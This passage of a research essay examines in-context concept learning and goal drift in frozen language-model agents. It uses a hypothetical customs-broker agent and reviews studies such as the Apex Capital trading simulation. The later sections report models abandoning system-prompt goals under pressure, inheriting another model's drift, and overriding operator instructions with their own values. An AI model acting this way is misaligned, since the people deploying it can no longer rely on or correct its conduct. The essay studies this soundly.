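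Translating a low-resource language with the help of a grammar book was for a while the standard example of a frozen model learning something new by reading. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. They also trained a small conventional translation system on those sentences, and it did about as well as a language model with the book. Grammatical information did help with tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed, when the model got it as a compact description of the language's features.

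The models seem to have translated Kalamang by matching words and phrases to examples and assembling the pieces, which doesn't require understanding its grammar. This weakens the claim that they learned the language from its description, but it doesn't show that models can't learn from explanations. Matching fragments raises translation scores of this kind, and the models tested are now two or three years old. CL-bench has many tasks where the answer depends on a stated rule, and models sometimes solve them.

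For the broker, the finding suggests storing several worked calculations beside the text of the return-share law. If the agent has only examples to learn the scheme from, it has to extract the structure itself. In a series of experiments with much simpler material, models extracted the structure but then failed to use it.

### Structure that a model finds but cannot use

In a 2025 experiment, Park, Lee and colleagues placed sixteen unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave a model a list of words made by stepping at random from one word to a neighbour. The list looks like nonsense to a reader who has never seen the grid, but the reader could work out the layout from the order of the words. After enough steps, the model's internal vectors for the words rearrange to match the grid. "Lamp" and "river" are unrelated in English, for example, but their vectors move closer together if the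 two words are neighbours on the grid.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced this with four open models and measured it in two ways. One measure is the share of the total squared distance between words that lies between neighbours:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

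Here $h_i$ is the model's average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. With three words in a row, two of the three pairs are neighbours. If the vectors are all equally far apart, $E$ is 2/3. If they line up at positions 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 4, and $E$ falls to 1/3. In the models, $E$ generally fell as the walk grew longer.

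This is about as close as experiments come to a new concept forming inside a frozen model. Nobody tells the model that there is a grid, and the relation between the words exists only in its context. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the model can use that relation in two tasks.

The easier task was to name a word that could come next in the walk. The model usually named a valid neighbour when the walk was at the start of its own reply and it only had to continue. It struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and it had to start a new reply. Its internal vectors matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer were enough to make it struggle to use what it had represented.

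The other task, called adaptive world modelling, adds a rule that the model has to apply on the grid. Suppose one column reads, from top to bottom, "lamp, river, coin, goat". After the walk, the model sees example pairs that follow the rule "two steps down", such as lamp → coin, and has to complete a new pair, such as river → goat. The walk never goes directly from "river" to "goat", so the model can't copy the answer from it. The open models did poorly. Their best results, on the four-by-four grid, were about 40%. For the rule "one step down", guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would get a third right.

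The models could mostly follow the rule itself. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of leaving the model to infer them, some models got more than 75% right. The words' vectors matched the grid less well in the example pairs than during the walk, so the structure had partly disappeared by the time the model needed it. This may help explain what went wrong. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert.

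Models that write out long reasoning before they answer might get around this, because reasoning in text can refer to things that the hidden vectors don't carry forward. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 did better than the open models. Some handled words arranged along a line reasonably well, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were near-perfect when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the grader was lenient and accepted any such mention, even if the model couldn't place any words on the grid.

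All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and an agent with a code tool could probably recover the grid by tabulating which words occur next to each other. But the pattern matters for designing a store, because a model can pick up regularities from raw material without being able to apply them, yet can use the same regularities immediately when they are written out in words. The customs agent would probably do better with an explicit account of how officers classify goods than with the thousand rulings it could be derived from. If no such account exists, the agent would have to write it.

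### Learning games by playing them

In ARC-AGI-3, most of the agent's task is to form its own account of the rules. ARC Prize's benchmark consists of 135 small turn-based games on a screen of coloured cells. The player is not told the rules or the aim, and has to work out both by pressing buttons and seeing what happens, then win a series of levels.

The games assume only what their makers call core knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the earlier versions of the test, gives objects, basic topology and simple arithmetic as examples. People with no training can solve all the games.

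The score depends on how many actions the player takes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline is the second-best of ten first-time human players, and each level scores

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore gets 1%. Trying everything until something works scores almost nothing. A high score means the agent learned the rules from about as little experience as a capable person would need.

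Scores rose very quickly during 2026. All the scores in the table come from ARC Prize's own plain set-up, which it now calls the Standard harness.

| Model | Month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The March figure is the launch score reported in Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Early coverage had slightly lower numbers, but no model scored above 1%. Two spring models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

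The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. There Astra scored 99.9%. With its reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out is 34 points above its best Standard result. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the same two changes brought a threefold gain, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put the new score at 38.3%, against an official 7.8%. (That is nearly five times as much, so OpenAI probably started from a different baseline.)

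By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't identify the harness used for each score, and its 99.95% for GPT-6 evidently comes from the Provider Adapter, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 62.7%.

### New concepts or skilled search over old ones?

The argument that a frozen model can learn new concepts rests on how Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes Astra wrote for itself as it played. It invented a shorthand for the objects on the screen and their behaviour, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a plan involving two mechanisms. No English word names those mechanisms. Astra had to notice that each was a single thing with its own way of moving, give it a symbol, and work out the symbol's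 rules. The plans it then made with these symbols worked. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which is hard to do by trial and error.

This was also missing from the grid experiments. There the structure stayed in hidden vectors and disappeared when the model needed it, whereas Astra wrote its structure down where later steps could read it. If having a concept means having a symbol that one can apply to new cases, combine with others and correct when a prediction fails, then Astra acquired some concepts with frozen weights, and the new knowledge existed outside the model as a page of text.

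Those who favour the other reading can accept all of that but deny that anything in the games was beyond the concepts Astra started with. The makers of the games restricted them to core knowledge so that culture and education wouldn't matter. A mechanism that extends and retracts, for example, is a combination of length, direction and attachment. The games are also deterministic and have definite goals, as ARC Prize points out when it declines to call Astra's result proof of general intelligence. Learning a game therefore amounts to searching a large but familiar space of possible rules, and computers are good at search. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the first milestone prize in this year's competition went to a small open model that treats each game as a coding problem and plays by writing and running Python.

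Training may also have taught the newer models which rules to try first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the games' format became public, so Anthropic could have trained on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual tasks. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 had improved much less on them than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of a particular genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

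The search reading seems better supported so far, though the evidence against new concepts is thin. Witness is one person's test, and the result is for Opus 5, which scored half as much as Astra on the Standard harness. The two readings also overlap. If Fodor was right, all concept learning is skilled search over combinations of old concepts, and Astra's differs from ours only in the concepts it starts with. ARC-AGI-3 goes beyond CL-bench by showing that a frozen model can find a new combination from its own experiments, without being told the rule.

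A cleaner test would control which concepts the model starts with. Developers could remove every trace of a concept, such as probability or negative numbers, from a model's training text, then have the trained model read a textbook chapter or play a game that depends on it. If the model learned the concept about as well as one trained on the full text, the concept could not have come from its training text. Such a test would be expensive, and removing a concept completely is hard because related ideas appear throughout the text. People talked about luck and debt, for example, long before they had the mathematics of probability and negative numbers.

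Every row of the table is a different set of weights, so the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% over six months doesn't measure what one frozen model learned. Without new weights, an operator can still improve the harness and the store, and the step from 62.7% to 99.9% shows that this can help a lot when the model is already good at working out rules. It may help very little when the model isn't. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that a broker might choose for its price, is listed at 89% on the first ARC test and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In the Duke University tests that The Decoder described at the launch, a harness built by hand for one game took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on that game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one.

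## When does learning a new fact amount to a change of goal?

The broker instructs the customs agent to give importers accurate advice on the duty they owe, and can keep that instruction and the model's weights the same for years. But how the agent carries out the instruction depends on what it believes about tariffs, customs officers and importers, and the store can change all of those beliefs. Most such changes are what the store is for, though some could leave the agent pursuing something the broker never asked for.

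### What an exact copy protects

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first published in October 2022, is about systems much more powerful than the customs agent. They argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could pursue the same values for millions of years. Their argument starts with how those values could be stored.

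Computers can preserve data almost perfectly by keeping several copies of every bit and regularly resetting all of them to the majority value. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden used the error rate of ordinary memory chips to estimate how well this would protect a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. With one copy, each bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies and a daily reset, over a million errors would still get through. With five, there is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte survives. The estimate assumes that errors strike independently and that somebody keeps replacing the hardware. A system prompt and a file of weights are far smaller and only have to last a few years, so storing them is not the broker's problem.

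Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It doesn't prevent changes that come from processing new data correctly, and an agent in a changing world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb to new situations. This learning would leave the agent's goal unchanged if the goal were a separate component, but people's values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Finnveden and colleagues write that if the same is true of an AI system, it is hard to be confident that learning would never shift its values.

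Finnveden and colleagues list hunger, ageing, social pressure and new information or arguments as things that change people's values. A frozen model doesn't get hungry or age, but social pressure and new information can still reach it as text, for example in importers' pleas and new rulings. Finnveden and colleagues think drift might be very rare, and that an institution could probably eliminate it with precautions such as frequent resets and fresh judges. They are less sure of this than of their claims about storage, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

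### Belief, meaning and goal

Suppose the government cuts the duty on one country's helmets from 8% to 5% until the end of the year. Three brokers run the same frozen model with the same instruction but different memory stores, and each has a customer with a €40,000 shipment of these helmets. All three agents correctly answer that the duty is €2,000.

| Agent | What it learned from its store | What changed | What would move its answer to €3,200 |
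|---|---|---|---|
| Relief agent | The rate is 5% until the end of the year | Its belief about the rate | The relief ends |
| Enforcement agent | In a hundred old files, officers charged 5% whatever the tariff | Its reading of "the duty they owe", which it now takes to mean what officers will collect | Officers start to collect the full amount |
| Repeat-business agent | Importers come back after they hear a low figure | Its goal, which is now to bring importers back | Importers who get a bigger bill than expected stop coming back |

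The relief agent has the same goal and a better belief. The enforcement agent's goal is worded the same, but the agent now interprets the words differently. The repeat-business agent has a different goal, although nobody has edited its instruction.

Researchers call the goal that best predicts what an agent does its effective goal, and they call a growing gap between that goal and the instructed one goal drift. In December, the three agents' answers about this shipment do not reveal a gap. In January, when the duty returns to 8%, the relief agent should switch to €3,200 while the others stay at €2,000. A broker who sees €2,000 in January still can't be sure that the goal has drifted, because the search may have missed the notice that the relief has ended. In that case, the agent has the right goal and an outdated belief.

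*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this for the problem of working out what people want from what they do, when they don't always act rationally. Behaviour results from a goal and a method of planning, and no amount of observed behaviour, in however many environments, determines a unique split between the two. For example, an agent that wants to give accurate advice and always picks the best way to do it behaves identically to one that wants to give inaccurate advice and always picks the worst way to do it. The second description is implausible, but the paper also shows that a preference for simple explanations can't separate the true split from others that would lead to seriously bad decisions. An observer has to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour.

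The broker can make such assumptions, for instance that the agent can multiply and believes a notice it has just read. The January test is informative under those assumptions, though the evidence on conflicts between the store and the weights suggests that the one about belief sometimes fails. Unlike someone who studies people, the broker can also read the store and run the same model again without the suspect notes. If the answer changes, the notes caused the change, but she still can't tell from this whether they changed a belief, a meaning or a goal. The note "Importers come back after they hear a low figure" is true, and it is harmless if the agent goes on quoting the right duty.

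### Three signs of drift

Finnveden and colleagues argue that whether a change is drift or an appropriate reaction to new information depends on the goal. They give three reasons to suspect drift, each of which works in some cases but fails in others.

**Contradiction.** An agent has drifted if its present aims contradict its original values, and those values were stated so clearly that any sensible listener would see the contradiction. Suppose the repeat-business agent writes a note that it should keep customers happy by quoting less than the legal duty. Nobody could reconcile that with accurate advice. The enforcement agent doesn't count as having drifted under this test, because it can claim to give accurate advice on what importers owe, in its own sense of "owe".

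The test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the broker's instructions include "always quote the rate printed in the tariff", and the government then brings in the return-share law, which replaces printed rates with a formula. An agent that calculates the rate breaks its literal instructions but does what the broker wants. An agent may also break an instruction for reasons other than learning. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents dropped instructions that opposed strongly held values, such as security and privacy, more readily than they dropped those values.

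Another test is to give an earlier, less-informed version of the system a short but faithful summary of what the later version now wants or how it reasons. If the earlier version is confident that the later one has broken a rule it never wanted broken, that suggests drift. This is easy to set up with a frozen model, because the earlier version is just the same weights with the launch-day store. The launch-day version would probably object if told that the agent now quotes €2,000 on goods with an 8% duty because officers rarely collect the rest. So this test can detect the drift in the enforcement agent, which the search for contradictions missed.

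It can also reject a justified update. Suppose an importer paid €40,000 for helmets and lent the factory moulds worth €10,000, and a new ruling counts such moulds as part of the goods' value. The agent correctly quotes duty of 8% on €50,000, which is €4,000. A judge told only that the agent now charges importers duty on more than the price they paid will probably call this overcharging. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary that omits any crucial information can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the process needs either a strict definition of "faithful" or a judge that condemns only when it is very sure.

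The judge needs that high bar because most changes in a working agent are probably fine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 2% of the changes it reviews are drift, and that it rejects 90% of those and 10% of the justified ones. Only about 16% of the changes it rejects would then be drift. As one precaution, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having other AI systems search for accurate summaries that the judge would reject. This would catch more drift but could also cause more false alarms, because a determined search will find an accurate summary that makes almost any change look bad.

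The broker could instead give the judge more information. But if the judge reads everything the agent has read, it is the same model with the same text, so whatever persuaded the agent will probably persuade the judge. The check is independent only while the judge lacks some of that text, and the missing text may be what justifies the change.

**Dependence on order.** An agent may have drifted if its judgment depends on the order in which it read the arguments, or on anything else it would itself consider irrelevant. Suppose an importer asks what duty applies to helmets with built-in cameras, and cameras are duty-free. Some rulings classify mixed products by their main use, and others by their most expensive part. Several copies of the agent read all the rulings in different orders. If the copies that read the main-use rulings first answer 8% and the rest answer 0%, their answers don't depend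 on the evidence alone.

This may have nothing to do with goals. Some models make better use of what comes early in their context, and the launch-day agent might have been just as inconsistent on the same question. Order is also sometimes relevant, since an agent that receives two undated notices should usually prefer the later one. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this by counting only facts that the judges consider irrelevant.

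The test misses drift that doesn't depend on order. All hundred of the enforcement agent's files point the same way, so every copy would reach the same wrong reading. Wei Dai made a related objection in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In* when the report came out. He imagined a civilisation with fixed values in which an AI finds a convincing argument for a better way to serve them, but the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share. Finnveden broadly agreed. He replied that a civilisation could make its thinking more reliable by repeating it under many conditions and having many different people and AIs review the arguments, but that how well this would work is an open question. Copies of one frozen model are a bad case for this approach. According to the report, redundancy removes uncorrelated errors, but the copies have identical weights and so the same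 flaws.

An institution that is very afraid of drift could keep its systems away from any information that the judges keep rejecting or can't agree about. Taken to an extreme, this would halt progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology too. A customs broker could do the same by refusing to store any ruling that changes how to calculate duty. The agent's reading of its instruction would then be less likely to drift, but its advice would be wrong.

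### When the model of the world is replaced

The three signs assume that the original goal still makes sense. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when it doesn't. An ontology here is the set of things and states in an agent's model of the world. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. If they don't, the agent can't plan until someone or something translates its goal into the terms of the new model.

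One solution is to define the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent might manipulate. For the customs agent, this approach would mean maximising importers' ratings, which would encourage it to quote low figures.

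De Blanc's own proposal is to build a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The value of a new state $s$ is then the average value of the old states that correspond to it:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Here $\phi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $s'$. To find $\phi$, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action directly. Both models should also predict the same observations.

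De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The third column of the table gives the translated goal. The last column applies the same map to a goal he did not consider, standing on the third of the four squares.

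| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives the translation because the agent can see when it is at the end. A goal of standing on the third square, by contrast, becomes a goal of standing on the fourth. That translation is defensible, but so is staying on the third, and the agent's original goal doesn't determine which one its programmers would have wanted. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. The search found several local solutions, and he reported the best from ten runs.

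The customs agent could face something similar. Suppose the government replaces duties on individual shipments with an annual levy on importers, 2% on the first €200,000 of goods and 10% on the rest. An importer who brings in €400,000 a year, and so pays €24,000, asks what she owes on a €40,000 shipment of helmets. Strictly, she owes nothing, because duty on a shipment no longer exists. The shipment is a tenth of the year's goods, so its share of the levy is €2,400. But without it she would pay €4,000 less. Each figure is a reasonable translation of "the duty they owe", and an agent that picked one would not have misread anything. The model also produces its answer directly from the old instruction and the new law, without an explicit map like $\phi$ that the broker could inspect.

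Some concepts survive a change of model better than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when an agent can be sure of this. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain the observations by different hidden quantities. If one agent's quantity meets two conditions, the other agent can always compute it from its own hidden quantities:

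- Once you know the quantity, separate parts of the world tell you nothing more about each other.
- Each part on its own is enough to determine the quantity.

Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are independent. So de Blanc's agent might recover its goal more easily than his example suggests, at least where the old and new physics predict the same readings. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further constraints, no other kind of concept has this guarantee. Many situations contain no concept that meets both conditions. The guarantee would not help with the levy, because the reform changes what happens at the border as well as how people describe it.

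### Do new beliefs change an agent's alignment?

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, applies the worry to agents built on language models. An agent's beliefs about the world govern how it acts on its goals. Most new beliefs make it better at pursuing those goals, but a few change what it treats as important. His main example is an agent whose developers trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and stores that conclusion, its values will apply very differently, even though neither its weights nor the wording of those values has changed. Herd also gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

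The agent in the first example has changed the meaning of a word in its goal, whereas the child may have cared about animals all along and only learned a fact, like the relief agent. Herd calls what changes "functional alignment", which covers both cases and may be the right thing to track for someone who has to live with the agent's behaviour. But because the term covers both, a change in functional alignment isn't always a fault. A broker should want her agent's behaviour to change a great deal when the law does.

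Herd's case depends on agents that choose for themselves what to remember. In April 2025 he knew of no agent with that kind of long-term memory, though several of the systems that write their own notes now come close. He also assumes that developers can't easily separate the learning that shifts alignment from the learning that makes an agent useful. His evidence that learning was already shifting alignment was thin. It consisted of reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware, and of models that made radical statements after talking to each other at length. He had not studied these reports in depth or reproduced them, and he called for proper experiments. He doesn't predict that drift will be harmful. An agent that reflects on its values might settle on a coherent set that is better or worse than the one it started with.

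On the opposing view, an agent could learn without limit and keep its goal, provided the two are separate. Such an agent would choose the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \sum_s P_t(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

where $P_t$ is its current estimate of what will happen and $U$ is the value of each outcome. Learning changes $P_t$ and leaves $U$ alone. Jim Buhler raised this in the discussion of the lock-in report, and Finnveden agreed that an institution with such systems could simply store the file that contains $U$ with enough redundancy. Most of the report's section on drift would then be unnecessary. He had mostly been imagining systems without this separation.

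The argument requires $U$ to be a distinct component that the learning process can't write to. It also requires the outcomes in $U$ to still exist in the agent's model after any amount of learning, which de Blanc's examples put in doubt. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, a programmer could define $U$ on one simple model and use a fixed procedure to translate it to every other model, but nobody has such a procedure for models of realistic size.

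The customs agent has this separation only in the wording of its instruction, which it can't edit. Any record that the search puts in the context can influence what the agent takes the instruction to mean. Herd's description therefore fits this agent better than the equation does, although how far its behaviour would shift has to be measured.

The broker can make the separation a little clearer by defining her terms. If the instruction read "the duty the law requires, whether or not anyone collects it", the enforcement agent's reading would contradict it, and the simplest of the three tests would catch it. But no definition written before the levy would have settled how much duty is due on a shipment under it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system which intends to do what its principal wants can ask for clarification when it meets a situation it doesn't understand. This would help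 here only if the agent noticed that the old question no longer has one answer, instead of quoting €2,400 as if it did.

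## Does accumulated context shift the goals of present-day agents?

Researchers have tested real models in situations much like that of the hypothetical repeat-business agent. They give an agent one goal in its system prompt, fill its context with text that favours another, and see which goal it acts on.

### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulated investment fund called Apex Capital and had the agent manage its portfolio quarter by quarter. The system prompt set the agent's goal, which was to maximise profits in some runs and to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio in others. Every stock suited one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

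The pressure came in the messages the agent received each quarter. An agent that was supposed to cut emissions read news about more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy investors, but received no instruction to change its goal. Colleagues also sent unrelated technical questions, and once the agent had started to buy the wrong stocks, it received favorable news about the fund's strategy.

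Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, later used the same simulation and scored drift in quarter $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5-0.5\,\frac{\text{aligned}_t-\text{misaligned}_t}{\text{total}_t}$$

If the fund has 100 units, with 70 invested as instructed and 30 in stocks that suit the other goal, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The score is 0 when all the money is invested as instructed and 1 when none of it is.

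Arike and colleagues had used a different score, the share of the budget invested as instructed without pressure minus the share invested as instructed under pressure. If the agent invests everything as instructed without pressure, this also gives 0.3. The scores differ when some money is left uninvested. With 70 units invested as instructed and 30 in cash, the older score is still 0.3, while the newer one is 0.15. The older score is also cumulative over the run, so earlier mistakes still count after an agent corrects itself. The newer one measures only the current state.

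Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and all four drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores were 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. This gap could reflect the models' own preferences or differences between the two sets of messages used to pressure them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to values that developers train into models, for example by pointing out how the agent could help a pension fund. Drift under pressure nearly disappeared when the prompt added that the agent had only one goal and should ignore the other.

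That prompt was not enough in a harder version of the test, where the agent had to pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions. It had to notice when it had reached a target, such as the fund passing $5 billion, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. It showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old stocks. The other models also failed more often by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

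At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. When an agent both acts on the wrong goal and names it, its behavior is harder to attribute to poor trading alone.

### Does the agent forget its goal or imitate its past?

Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. A longer phase pushed the system prompt further back in the context and added more examples of the agent seeking profit, and either change could explain the increase. Arike and colleagues separated the two explanations with two ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the setup to see whether the effect remains.

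The first test replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. If distance from the system prompt caused the drift, the drift should have stayed about the same. Instead, almost all the drift scores fell substantially, and they rose only slightly as the filler grew longer.

In the second experiment, Arike and colleagues kept the messages to the agent but replaced each of its responses with a sentence of random strings. A model that only imitated its own past would keep producing nonsense and never trade. Drift rose with the number of nonsense responses, and the models that had drifted most in the original test also tended to drift most here. However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence for imitation "only suggestive".

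They also swapped the models' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued one of GPT-4o mini's runs. Again, most individual differences were too small to be statistically significant, and large gaps between the models remained. But if imitation is the main cause of drift, thousands of pages of tariff text are less likely to make a customs agent drift than a record of the times it quoted too low a figure.

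### Taking over another agent's record

Menon and colleagues ran the test on newer models, mostly from 2025. They gave each model a profit goal and a more explicit prompt, and put it under pressure for 30 simulated quarters. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed practically no drift.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had another model continue from its record for ten more. The same kind of takeover can happen when a broker switches models in the middle of a long case. The table's first column of results covers this takeover, and the other two cover different tests of whether a model follows its system prompt.

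| Model | Kept to its goal after the takeover | Followed a system prompt that changed during the run | Followed the system prompt when a user message contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Not consistently | Yes | Sometimes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
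| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | Often |

Models that reason before they answer did better after the takeover, but several seemed to identify the right goal without acting on it. Results also varied a lot between runs.

Taking over after 32 quarters of a temporary goal was even harder, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models mostly put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. In the customs office, the equivalent would be an agent that quotes the correct duty on new shipments but leaves last month's wrong quotes uncorrected.

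For the middle test, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions its goal instead, without pointing out the change. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The pressure now favoured profit too, which may have contributed. If the broker edits her agent's instructions, starting new sessions would be safer than assuming that the open ones will follow the new instructions.

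Results in the last column did not reliably predict those in the first. Qwen3 usually obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted it, yet it adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched goals immediately when the system prompt changed, but it followed a user message that conflicted with the system prompt.

Some of the drift came from a misunderstanding. Arike and colleagues' prompt told the agent to invest its whole budget, but didn't make clear that this included money already in stocks. When Menon and colleagues made this explicit, GPT-5 mini went from following its goal imperfectly after a takeover to following it consistently. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning did slightly worse. So part of a drift score can come from the agent reading the instruction differently, as with the enforcement agent.

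Menon and colleagues also tested an agent in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths in the queue and messages from the hospital's administration pushed it to treat the sickest first. Drift was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient was ahead. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first and the other is last, the uninsured patient is ahead in two of the four pairs, and the score is 0.5.

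In the queue-sorting test, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Only Qwen3 still drifted notably after a takeover under pressure, and only Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a takeover that involved a temporary goal. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than running a portfolio. However, they ran each version only five times, and two models that had resisted pressure in the trading test, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, drifted in this one.

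The emergency room example also shows how much a drift score depends on the instruction. An agent that starts to treat the sickest patients first gets a bad score for doing what most doctors would do. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, the instruction and the model's trained values conflicted in a similar way. GPT-5 mini had to write payment software that skipped a security check for speed, while the code contained comments in favor of the check. By the ninth of twelve tasks, it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. When the instruction required the check and the comments favored speed, it hardly drifted. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, dropped an instruction to protect users' privacy in response to comments that the data would be more useful without protection. So values from training can make drift more likely in one direction, and the direction depends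 on the model.

### What debate and reading do to a model's opinions

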